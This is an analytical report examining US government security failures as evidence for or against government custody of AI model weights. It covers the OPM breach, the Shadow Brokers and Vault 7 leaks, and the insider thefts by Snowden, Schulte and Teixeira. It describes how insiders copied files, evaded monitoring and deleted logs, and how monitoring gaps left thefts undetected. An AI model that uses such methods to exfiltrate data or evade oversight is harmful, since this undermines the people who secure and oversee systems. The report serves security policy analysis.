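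The committee's staff linked the breaches to two groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, which security companies had tied to China. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that the link rested on similar malware, infrastructure and methods. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, would say only that the attack came from overseas. In 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, publicly listed the OPM theft among China's thefts of Americans' data while announcing the indictment of four Chinese soldiers for hacking the credit bureau Equifax. The indictment did not include charges over OPM.

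Barr also attributed the breaches of the hotel chain Marriott and the health insurer Anthem to the same Chinese effort, so large companies had fared no better against it.

### What OPM fixed

OPM told the House Oversight Committee in June 2016 that it had introduced two-factor login for every user, put its security staff under one chief, and limited remote access to government-owned computers. It had also installed software that stops data such as Social Security numbers from leaving the network without permission, and hired new people for the top technical jobs.

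OPM made slower progress on the less visible work. After the breach, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* found that up to 23 major systems lacked a valid authorisation, about twice as many as a year earlier. OPM had paused authorisation reviews while it rebuilt its network.

Inspectors general grade agencies' security from level 1, where staff improvise, to level 5, where good practice is routine and constantly updated. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that OPM reached level 3 in fiscal 2024. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) put it back at level 2, where an agency has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently. OPM just missed level 3. Its average was 2.49, and the auditors rounded 2.5 up to 3 elsewhere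 in the same table. The two grades also aren't strictly comparable, because the auditors added a category for fiscal 2025.

The auditors praised OPM's two-factor login, the safeguard missing in 2014. But 19 of the 55 systems they examined didn't meet the government's basic standard for logging, and OPM wasn't feeding logs into its monitoring system for use in investigations. Ten years earlier, poor logs had left investigators unable to say what the hackers had taken, and they would have much the same problem if one of those 19 systems were breached.

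### Intrusions since 2020

Other agencies had the OPM case to learn from, and foreign hackers still got into several of them.

- **SolarWinds (2020).** Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to network-management software from the company SolarWinds, and used it to enter nine federal agencies. Officials reported no break-in to classified networks.
- **Microsoft email (2023).** Hackers based in China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at the State and Commerce departments, including the commerce secretary's. The mailboxes were unclassified.
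- **Treasury (2024).** Chinese state hackers stole a key from BeyondTrust, which supplied the Treasury with remote technical support, and used it to reach staff computers. The Treasury said the documents they could see were unclassified.
- **SharePoint (2025).** Hackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and reportedly reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for Los Alamos. The Energy Department said the attack affected very few systems, and press reports mentioned no known loss of classified information.

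Each of these attacks came through a supplier's product or key. Two-factor login, whose absence did so much harm at OPM, does little against a malicious update or a forged login. Any agency or AI company that buys the same software faces the same risk. In the email case, the State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and a federal review board later blamed Microsoft's security failures.

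In August 2026, US officials said that Chinese state hackers had breached the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and NASA (Kelly, 2026, *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*). TechRadar's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* also lists the Senate as a victim and describes how the hackers hid behind a large network of hijacked household and office devices. The list of victims doesn't show whether the hackers reached a classified network, since a department such as Justice runs both classified and unclassified networks.

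In September the FBI was pursuing hackers who had stolen its employees' data, according to *FBI hunting the hackers who stole its employees' sensitive data* (McLaughlin, 2026). *FBI and Pentagon Staff Records Exposed in Breaches Disclosed Days Apart* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also left more than 3 million personnel records accessible for nine months, including social security numbers, addresses and military jobs. YAC News is a small outlet, and the Pentagon records may not have been stolen. Both cases involved the same kind of data as the OPM breach, and neither report describes a loss of classified files.

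Then in November hackers got into a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. A source told the Associated Press that the hackers took nothing classified, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). Officials believed they used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released a few months earlier. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* lists two more breaches from the same weeks, one of the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious payments and one of an FBI database of warrants and background checks. Officials hadn't said how the hackers got into the Treasury bureau or which of its systems they reached.

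### The people who defend federal networks

Civilian agencies rely on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that took over US-CERT's work. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that CISA was understaffed after layoffs, had uncertain leadership, and had been disrupted by intermittent government shutdowns. Lohn leads a team that studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University.

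Some audits show similar strain inside agencies. SC Media's *Audit finds weakened CFPB cybersecurity program* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fell from level 4 to level 2 in fiscal 2025, which its auditors blamed on staff cuts and the loss of contractors who had monitored and tested its systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs also did badly in its fiscal 2025 audit, MeriTalk reports, though the department says the auditors missed much of its recent progress. The White House changed its national cyber director in November, after President Trump dismissed the previous one for lacking cybersecurity credentials, according to Cybernews.

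These cuts are weak evidence about how well an isolated, classified site would protect weights, because the NSA and the Pentagon lead the defence of military and intelligence networks. They matter more for proposals that leave the weights with developers and offer them federal help. Lohn suggests that CISA might be able to order AI companies to take particular security measures, or at least to report breaches, but a short-staffed agency would struggle to check that they had complied.

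### The reply that these were unclassified systems

Supporters of government custody can reply that an air-gapped network would have made most of the attacks above much harder. X2 logged in from outside. The code in the SolarWinds update had to contact its controllers over the internet before they could use it. A hacker who got malware onto an air-gapped network would still have to get terabytes of weights out.

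Isolation is a strong defense against remote theft, but it has failed before. In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB stick into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and a foreign intelligence service's malware spread across the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, disclosed this two years later. He said the malware could have sent data to foreign servers, but didn't say whether it had. Classified networks also run commercial software, so staff could unknowingly carry in a compromised update.

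The reply also doesn't address OPM's behavior. Lohn says most major past intrusions came from poor basic practice, such as default passwords and missing two-factor login, which take no great creativity to fix. OPM had been ordered to fix its logins by a deadline and had received years of critical audits, but it still didn't fix them in time. Classifying a system doesn't remove the habit of putting security off. A site built to hold a few models would have an easier job than an agency with 47 major systems, and probably far more attention from the top. But the annual audits that exposed OPM's failures cover unclassified systems, so the public would have much less chance of learning whether a classified site was following its own rules.

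Some of what a thief needs would be outside the classified network anyway. Staff records, contractors' accounts and building plans are often unclassified, and X1's stolen manuals show how such material can help in planning a later theft. A foreign service that wanted weights from an isolated site could begin by searching the OPM files for older staff who had once been in debt.

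## Stolen hacking tools: the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 leaks

The hacking tools that leaked from the NSA and the CIA are the closest thing to model weights that the US government is known to have lost. As with weights, anyone who copies them can use them immediately. Both agencies employ people to break into other countries' systems, so they should have understood attackers far better than OPM did.

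### What the Shadow Brokers released

On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a link on Twitter to a set of hacking tools and offered to auction more for at least a million bitcoin. The group claimed to have hacked the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a very skilled team that most researchers believe is part of the NSA, and gave some tools away as proof. Fortune (2016) reported that these targeted firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network, from Cisco, Juniper and other makers. The newest files appeared to date from 2013, and several shared names with NSA programs in the documents that Snowden leaked that year.

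The group later published many of the tools for free, so the auction was probably a hoax, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's May 2026 report *Hakerzy widma. Zagadka cyberbezpieczeństwa, której nikt nie rozwiązał*. On 31 October 2016 the group released what Fortune (2016) described as a list of hundreds of the Equation Group's targets from the 2000s, which exposed old operations as well as tools. The most damaging release came on 14 April 2017 and included an exploit called EternalBlue.

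### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break in. EternalBlue used a flaw in Windows to let an attacker run code on another computer on the same network without its user doing anything. The NSA had known about the flaw for several years and hadn't told Microsoft, because it wanted to keep using it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and some people guessed that the NSA had warned the company. But many owners hadn't installed the update, and *The Shadow Brokers*, an online reference article, cites a count of more than 200,000 systems infected with the leaked tools within two weeks.

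In May 2017 North Korean hackers built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked a computer's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to release them. Dagens PS's *Shadow Brokers*, a Swedish article from 2026, says WannaCry reached 200,000 computers in 150 countries in less than a day and caused up to almost $4 billion in damage. British hospitals cancelled operations and diverted ambulances. A British security researcher stopped the outbreak, partly by luck, after he found what amounted to an off switch in the code.

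NotPetya followed in June. Russian hackers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost the data on 45,000 computers. tportal's *Izveli pljačku stoljeća, ismijali špijune i nestali*, a Croatian article, gives a damage estimate of about $10 billion. NotPetya also had other ways to spread, so the NSA's loss of its tools can't account for all of the damage. The totals are rough, and Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says only that the two attacks caused billions of dollars in damage.

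The tool worked as well for North Korea and Russia as it had for the NSA, and they were using it within weeks. Most of the people they hurt had no connection to American intelligence. Zachurski's *Agencja Bezpieczeństwa Narodowego USA wstrząśnięta ujawnieniem jej tajemnic*, a Polish news agency report from November 2017 based on the *New York Times*, lists hospitals in three countries, a French car plant and a chocolate factory in Tasmania among the victims of the leaked tools. Researchers were still making discoveries from the leak in 2026, when a name in the files led them to malware from 2005 that apparently tampered with software used by Iranian nuclear scientists.

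### The group that had some of the tools first

In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported in *Buckeye* that another group had used some of these tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The group, also called Buckeye, had been spying on organisations since at least 2009. On 31 March 2016 it used a version of DoublePulsar, a back door that the Shadow Brokers released a year later, against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec doesn't name the countries behind hacking groups, but CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions, describes Buckeye as Chinese.

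Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar could run on newer releases of Windows than the leaked one, so it probably didn't come from the leak. The group never used the NSA's control program for such tools, which suggests that it had only a few of the agency's tools. Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got them, but its best-supported guess is that the group watched an Equation Group attack, captured the network traffic and built its own version from that. Symantec thought it less likely that Buckeye had broken into a poorly secured Equation Group server or that an insider had passed the tools on.

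If the first guess is right, the NSA lost the tool by using it, and better protection of its own copy wouldn't have helped. An agency can use AI weights without letting them leave its control, so in that case supporters of government custody can fairly say that the Buckeye case isn't evidence about how safely the government would store them.

The case also shows how long a loss can go unnoticed. Buckeye used the tools on other people's computers, where security companies can look for traces, yet CBS News quotes a Symantec director who was surprised that nobody had noticed for two years. Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and American prosecutors indicted three alleged members that November, but someone went on using the tools until at least September 2018. A thief who ran stolen weights on their own machines might leave nothing for a security company to find.

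### The unknown source

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Zachurski reports that after 15 months of investigation, the NSA still didn't know whether it had been hacked or an insider had leaked them. Rzeczpospolita reports that nobody had been arrested or charged over the leak by May 2026. The most widespread theory is that Russian intelligence created the Shadow Brokers for propaganda, while former NSA employees suspected a current or former colleague. Both could be true, since a Russian service could have published what an insider took.

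In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017), the security specialist Bruce Schneier considered it very unlikely that someone at the NSA had accidentally put the wrong server on an outside network. He also doubted that a foreign service would publish what its own spy had delivered while that spy was still in danger, since no one would spy for it again. He guessed that if there had been a spy, the arrest came before the first release. He also raised the possibility that the files came from a man the FBI had arrested in August 2016.

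Harold Martin began working at government agencies in 1993 as a contractor for what would be at least seven private companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he began taking classified material home in the late 1990s and kept it in his house and car until August 2016. Press reports put the total at about 50 terabytes. He worked with the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, from 2012 to 2015, which fits the dates of the newest files in the first release. But the Shadow Brokers kept posting messages signed with their own cryptographic key while Martin was in jail, so he can't have been the publisher.

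NTD reports that prosecutors never linked Martin, an NSA contractor, to the Shadow Brokers, and his lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder who never betrayed his country. According to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019), officials never found proof that he shared any of the material he took. A judge sentenced him to nine years in July 2019 for keeping it. Someone could still have copied the hacking tools from him, but no public evidence shows that anyone did.

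Nghia Pho wrote software in the same hacking unit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*, he took Top Secret material home from 2010 to March 2015, on paper and in digital form. RFE/RL (2018) reports that his home computer ran antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and that American authorities believe Russian intelligence used the software to reach the files. A court sentenced him to 66 months in prison in 2018. Nobody has publicly shown that his files were the ones the Shadow Brokers published.

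The NSA's director, Michael Rogers, described the damage from the loss in a letter to Pho's judge (NSA, 2018). The material included a large volume of collection tools and had been on devices connected to the internet. Rogers wrote that once the government loses control of such material, it often has to treat it as compromised, whether or not anyone took it. The NSA abandoned some important projects and spent heavily on accounting for every exposed item.

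Pho and Martin are relevant to whether the government could keep AI weights secure, even if neither had anything to do with the Shadow Brokers. Both passed the government's highest-level background checks, and both carried secrets out of secure buildings for years. A two-terabyte model is much smaller than the amount of data press reports say Martin took home.

### How the CIA lost its tools

Joshua Schulte leaked the files about CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks began publishing on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. He wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence from 2012 to 2016 and for a time helped administer a server where his colleagues built theirs. The files showed how the agency broke into Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices, according to TRT World's *Ex-staffer convicted in 'biggest theft' of secret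 info in CIA history*.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes what prosecutors proved at trial. In March 2016, managers moved Schulte to another branch after he had disputes with a colleague. In April, he used his administrator privileges to regain control of a project he had lost. The CIA discovered this, warned him and decided to take those privileges away from the developers. But Schulte had secretly kept a way in, and on 20 April, after his colleagues had left the office, he used it to copy the centre's entire archive of tools from the backups. He then deleted hundreds of log files and sent the archive to WikiLeaks from home.

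Schulte denied everything. He defended himself at a retrial in 2022 and told the jury that hundreds of people had access to the files and could have stolen them. If that was true, the CIA had shared its tools widely. The jury convicted him of the theft and the leak that July. Another jury had convicted him in 2020 of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, and a third convicted him in 2023 over images of child sexual abuse. In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years, most of it for the leak, according to AP's *Ex-CIA computer engineer gets 40 years in prison*.

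### The CIA's own findings

An internal CIA team reviewed the loss and reported to the director in October 2017. The government later released a heavily redacted part of the team's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) through the court case. The team called the theft the largest data loss in CIA history and described everyday security at the Center for Cyber Intelligence as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator-level passwords and could access old data indefinitely. The centre had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives. It had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments, so the need-to-know rule did little to limit what one person could reach.

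The network had passed its official security review and met every CIA requirement in force at the time. Unlike OPM, which had failed to follow its rules, the CIA had set rules for this network that were too weak. Staff had long built special systems for their missions outside the control of the agency's main computer department, and no single official had the power to make those systems secure. The CIA had already put stronger safeguards on its main network, but the team wrote that it had been too slow to extend them, despite seeing repeated breaches at other agencies.

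The team blamed a culture that often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, and a rush to build weapons for urgent missions. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that AI companies' security suffers because they are racing each other. The CIA's hackers had no commercial rivals and neglected security anyway. An agency that took custody of a model to stay ahead of China would face similar pressure, though perhaps less if its only job was to guard the weights.

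The team estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because the network didn't monitor users' activity and the CIA couldn't reconstruct the theft. Evidence at the trial pointed towards the lower part of the range. *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2020) includes an account of the trial that describes Schulte checking that about a terabyte had transferred properly. Schneier also notes that the CIA later became more certain of the amount.

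The CIA didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it almost a year later. The team admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state that kept quiet, the agency might still not have known, and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's special mission systems. This is the team's most worrying finding for AI weights, because a foreign service that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

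The network also had a folder called Gold, which contained the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The team judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have it, because the folder was better protected than the rest, its several terabytes were harder to take out, and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer and more useful ones were in Gold. Supporters of government custody could cite this as a sign that a small, well-guarded store can stay secure even when the network around it is badly run. But the team was partly guessing, since it had no monitoring records that could show whether anyone had opened the folder and copied it.

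The team recommended special protection for hacking tools, including separate systems and strict need-to-know rules. It also found that the CIA had missed warning signs about staff who posed a risk, partly because its medical, personnel and security offices didn't share what they knew.

### Whether the agencies improved

The public knows little about what followed. Senator Ron Wyden (2020), a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, released the task force's findings with a letter to the director of national intelligence. In 2014, Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the security orders that bind civilian agencies, expecting them to do better on their own. Wyden called the exemption a mistake. The intelligence agencies' inspector general had found that 20 earlier security recommendations had still not been carried out in 2019.

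Wyden based his other examples on what outsiders could see. Intelligence agencies hadn't put two-factor login on the accounts that control their internet addresses, 15 months after civilian agencies were ordered to. His staff found that the CIA hadn't turned on a standard protection against forged email that nearly 80 percent of federal agencies had adopted. He also cited press reports that the main Top Secret network didn't require two-factor login. A defence official had said in August 2019 that her agency was looking to add it. The lack of two-factor login had let the second hacker into OPM in 2014.

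The letter is now six years old, and the agencies may have fixed all of these problems since. Weak email protection on a public website is also poor evidence of how well a classified site is run. The report on the Top Secret network is more troubling, but outsiders can't check it, and the inspector general's recommendations are classified. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the agencies' own assurances about whether they would guard weights better than they guarded their tools.

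### How much harm Vault 7 did

Prosecutors said the Vault 7 leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff and sources at risk, and a former senior official called it a "digital Pearl Harbor" at the trial. However, Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) calls the leaks largely inconsequential, because most of them were instruction manuals for old tools.

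WikiLeaks published guides and a limited amount of source code from Vault 7, so criminals got much less from it than from EternalBlue. But the CIA had to assume that WikiLeaks, and anyone who had got into WikiLeaks's systems, had everything Schulte took. It would have had to replace tools that foreign targets could now recognise. The CIA's hacking centre had no plan for limiting the damage if its tools leaked, which probably increased the cost. Judge Furman said that nobody would ever know the full extent of the damage.

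### Where weights differ from hacking tools

A software maker can fix the flaw that an exploit depends on. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue before WannaCry appeared, so computers with the update were protected from that exploit. Symantec found another flaw that Buckeye was using and reported it in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it the following March. These fixes take months to arrive and longer to spread, but they make a stolen tool steadily less useful even though nobody can get the copies back.

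A software patch can block a stolen hacking tool, but no patch can disable stolen model weights. If a thief uses a model to find flaws in software, defenders can fix each one they discover, but the thief can ask the model to look for more. The model's other abilities, such as writing code or helping with research, don't depend on a flaw that anyone could fix. A stolen model loses value mainly because newer models overtake it. The hacking tool leaks understate the danger in this respect, because an agency that lost a frontier model would have fewer ways to limit the damage than the NSA had in 2017.

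A leaked hacking tool also becomes less useful to its owner. Once security companies can recognise it, targets can block it and trace old attacks back to whoever used it. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, said that after such a leak an agency more or less has to start over. By contrast, a developer whose model weights were stolen could go on running and selling the model as before, but it would lose its lead over the thief.

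The other large difference is that weights are harder to run, which makes them safer than hacking tools. WannaCry was less than four megabytes and ran on the ordinary computers it infected. A model with a trillion parameters has to fit into the memory of specialised chips, which takes at least one large AI server for a single copy and many more to serve thousands of users or run many copies. A criminal gang that downloaded a frontier model could rent these servers, but it would have to pay for them and hide its activity from their owner. If someone published stolen weights as the Shadow Brokers published their tools, far fewer people could use them in the first few weeks.

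This protection is weakest against the thieves who worry Aschenbrenner and RAND most. China has large data centres, and American chip export limits affect how many copies of a model it could run more than whether it could run one at all. The running cost, which RAND estimated to be very low, probably wouldn't deter a state that had gone to the trouble of stealing the weights.

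## Insiders with clearances: the Snowden disclosures and the Discord leak

An isolated network doesn't stop someone who works on it from carrying files out. Schulte took the CIA's tools this way, and Martin carried classified files home for almost two decades. The government relies on vetting and the need-to-know rule to stop such people. Edward Snowden got past both in 2012 and 2013, and Jack Teixeira did the same ten years later, after the government had spent years trying to fix the weaknesses Snowden used.

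### How Snowden took the files

In March 2012 Snowden, who worked for the NSA contractor Dell, moved to the agency's site in Hawaii as a systems administrator. Systems administrators keep the computers running, so they can reach far more files than ordinary users. The fullest official account of what he did there is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee's staff wrote it without interviewing Snowden or his colleagues, who might be witnesses at a trial. They relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues.

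Snowden began copying files in bulk on 12 July 2012. He used two ordinary download tools, wget and DownThemAll, which the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators, and wrote simple scripts that fetched numbered web pages one after another. He then used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives. He also asked several co-workers for their login credentials to open files his own account couldn't. The committee says none of this required advanced computer skills.

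Another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job, which included moving large numbers of files between servers. His job was also the reason the NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic didn't go off. He eventually moved the files onto removable media from a type of desktop computer that left a gap in the NSA's controls. In March 2013 he took a job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk didn't have that type of computer, so he drove twenty minutes to his old building after hours to take files out.

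In May 2013, Snowden told Booz Allen that he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong. The company started looking for him when his leave ran out, and reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the *Guardian* published the first story based on his documents. He had begun copying files in bulk almost eleven months earlier.

The need-to-know rule did little to restrict Snowden. His administrator privileges gave him access across the compartments that limit other staff, and he used credentials lent by colleagues to reach more of them. One of those colleagues lost their clearance and resigned.

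### What his vetting missed

Snowden's record shows that background investigations can be shallow in practice, although supporters of government custody count their depth among the state's advantages over a company. At the CIA, his supervisor counselled him about his behaviour six times in seven months, and superiors later advised against letting him return to his overseas post. When he applied for NSA contract work in 2009, the NSA checked the clearance database that intelligence agencies share and found nothing against him. An entry appeared about three weeks later, but the database didn't alert the NSA. The entry's contents are redacted, and the committee wasn't sure that the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known.

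The CIA did see the entry in 2010 and refused Snowden access to its information. Within two years he was an administrator on NSA networks in Hawaii.

Snowden was also due for a new background investigation in 2010. A company working for OPM completed it in May 2011 and reported nothing negative. A later review by the government's counterintelligence chief found that the investigators never tried to verify his time at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there, and didn't check his account of a past security violation. The only character references they had were his mother and his girlfriend.

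Better vetting might not have revealed what Snowden would do, because people still disagree about why he did it. He has said that his breaking point was misleading testimony about surveillance that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave Congress in March 2013. The House Intelligence Committee calls him a disgruntled employee, and notes that he began copying files eight months before the testimony and only weeks after an NSA manager rebuked him for an angry email. The dates count against his account, but they don't prove that he acted out of grievance. A colleague from an earlier posting recalled him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, but a colleague in Hawaii recalled that he had no doubts about the legality of the NSA's work.

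### Documents taken and documents published

The committee says that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, a Top Secret network that all the intelligence agencies share. By August 2016, news organisations had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of them.

Snowden has said that he took far fewer documents, and that investigators counted files he had only opened. Officials also seem unsure which files matter. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents to work out the worst that could have happened. The intelligence agencies sorted them into those that had appeared in the press, those that Snowden had probably collected along with them, and the rest. They assessed only a small part, and as of May 2016 they had no plans to assess most of the documents. The committee thought that even Snowden probably didn't know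 everything in the collection.

The public record also does not establish who else has the documents. The committee says that Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he reached Moscow, and it quotes a senior member of Russia's parliament who said in 2016 that Snowden had shared intelligence. Snowden denies giving the full collection to anyone.

The committee's critics regard the review as an attack on Snowden. One, writing on Common Dreams (2016), called its public summary one-sided and contemptuous of fact, and complained that the rest was secret. A redacted version of the full text came out that December. The review is probably more reliable on Snowden's methods, which the NSA reconstructed from computer records, than on his character.

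The number of documents Snowden took is a better measure of the NSA's security than the number journalists published. Even if the true total were a tenth of the official one, an administrator would still have taken 150,000 classified documents. Journalists limited the visible harm by withholding most of what Snowden gave them, but a spy who stole a model would have no such reason for restraint.

### The order that came too early and the reforms that came late

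The government had recognised the danger of insiders before Snowden copied anything. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, sent hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which told every agency with classified networks to set up a programme for detecting insider threats and created a task force to write common standards. Its standards, issued in November 2012, called for monitoring what users did on all classified networks. By then Snowden had been copying files for four months. Congress later set a deadline of October 2014 for applying the standards fully on the most sensitive networks.

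In June 2013, the NSA started its own campaign, Secure the Net, with 40 security measures. Besides the two-person approvals and staff monitoring that Anne Neuberger described to AI Frontiers, the agency ran independent audits to find breaches of its rules. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) assessed how well the agency had carried out some of the measures. The public can read a redacted copy because the *New York Times* sued for it (Kahn, *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms*, 2017).

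The auditors examined seven measures that they considered especially important for stopping insiders.

| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different levels of access | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
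| Monitor all privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
| Cut the number of privileged users | Not done effectively; the number rose |
| Cut the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively; the number rose |

Before the leak, the NSA didn't know how many people had privileged access. It had kept the count in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce, and its list of people allowed to use removable media had become corrupted. In 2013 officials revoked some users' privileges, made them reapply, and reported a reduction, but they couldn't support the starting number. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. In June 2015 the NSA had told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete.

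The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time, and that nobody can remove all risk from insiders. The auditors accepted that, but thought a proper plan would have let the agency measure its progress. The auditors picked the riskiest measures rather than a random sample, so the other 33 may have gone better, but the measures in the table bear most directly on an administrator with a USB stick. According to a 2018 news story reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, the NSA's inspector general found that, five years after Snowden, the agency still hadn't put plans for multi-person access to data centres into practice, and staff weren't scanning some removable media for viruses.

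The House committee thought that three simple changes would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took: detecting misuse of download tools, disabling USB ports and disc drives for staff who didn't need them, and requiring two people for every transfer to removable media.

### The Discord leak

Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and received a Top Secret clearance in 2021. He was a network technician in the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod, a job that gave him access to JWICS. Technicians need access to the computers but rarely need to read the intelligence on them.

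From early 2022, Jack Teixeira posted classified information to small groups on Discord. At first he typed out passages, and later he took printed documents home and photographed them. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that the files showed the United States had warned Ukraine of Russian attacks, and that some of them strained US relations with South Korea and Israel. Other users spread the photographs, newspapers reported them in early April 2023, and the FBI arrested Teixeira, who was 21, a week later.

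Teixeira's colleagues had seen signs of trouble. In September 2022 someone saw him pocket notes he had taken from classified material, and a supervisor told him to stop taking notes. The next month he asked unusually specific questions at an intelligence briefing, and his superiors ordered him to stop searching for intelligence. In January 2023 a unit member again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. CBS News reports that the Air Force's inspector general counted at least four incidents that the unit didn't handle properly, though his supervisors didn't know he was posting documents online.

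The inspector general concluded that Teixeira had acted alone, but that members of his unit had enabled him. Benjamin (2023), summarising the findings in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, names two main contributing factors: the unit's poor security culture and some members' deliberate failure to report what they knew. Some of those members feared that security officials would overreact. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, the inspector general thought that a report from any of them could have shortened the leak by several months.

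Leaders had also blurred the need-to-know rule. They encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings so the technicians would understand why their work mattered, and the inspector general found that this made it harder to question why a technician wanted to see a particular document.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. It removed Colonel Sean Riley from command of the wing and gave the mission of Teixeira's intelligence group to other units (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak*, 2023). Other members received penalties outside the courts (WBUR, *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case*, 2023). This was an improvement on OPM, where auditors had complained that officials faced no consequences for security lapses, but it came after the damage. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts in March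 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

### Would the controls built after Snowden have caught Teixeira?

| | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Contract systems administrator, then analyst | Air National Guard network technician |
| Motive | Disputed: surveillance concerns or a workplace grievance | To impress and inform online friends, by most accounts |
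| Method | Bulk copying, then removable media | Typed passages, then photographs of printed pages |
| Time before discovery | Almost 11 months | More than a year |
| How it came out | News stories based on his documents | Documents circulating online |

Most of the measures the NSA adopted after Snowden are aimed at bulk copying, but Teixeira read documents one at a time and carried out paper. He used no download tools or USB stick, so a rule requiring two people for transfers to removable media wouldn't have affected him. The NSA's campaign also covered only its own networks, so it didn't reach Teixeira, a guardsman on Cape Cod.

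Obama's 2011 order did apply to him, because it covered every agency with classified networks. Software that compared what a technician read with what his job required might have flagged him early, and so might a log of who printed what. In July 2023 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a new office to oversee the monitoring of users across the Pentagon's networks, which suggests that monitoring was still patchy almost twelve years after the 2011 order.

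More software might not have been enough, however. People in the unit had already seen him taking notes, so an alert would have given them no new information, and someone would still have had to decide whether to act on it. Monitoring helps most if the alerts go to people outside the unit, who don't work with the suspect or have to explain his behaviour to their own commander.

Continuous vetting, which has largely replaced reinvestigating people every few years, would also have had trouble. It runs automated checks of records such as arrests and debts, so it would miss a supervisor's note that stayed in the unit's files.

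### Warning signs

In a 2005 study, the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of insiders sabotaging computer systems. Most of these insiders had a grievance from work, and most had already behaved in ways that worried someone. Schulte, who fought with a colleague and then with his managers, fits this pattern well, and Snowden fits it if the committee is right about him.

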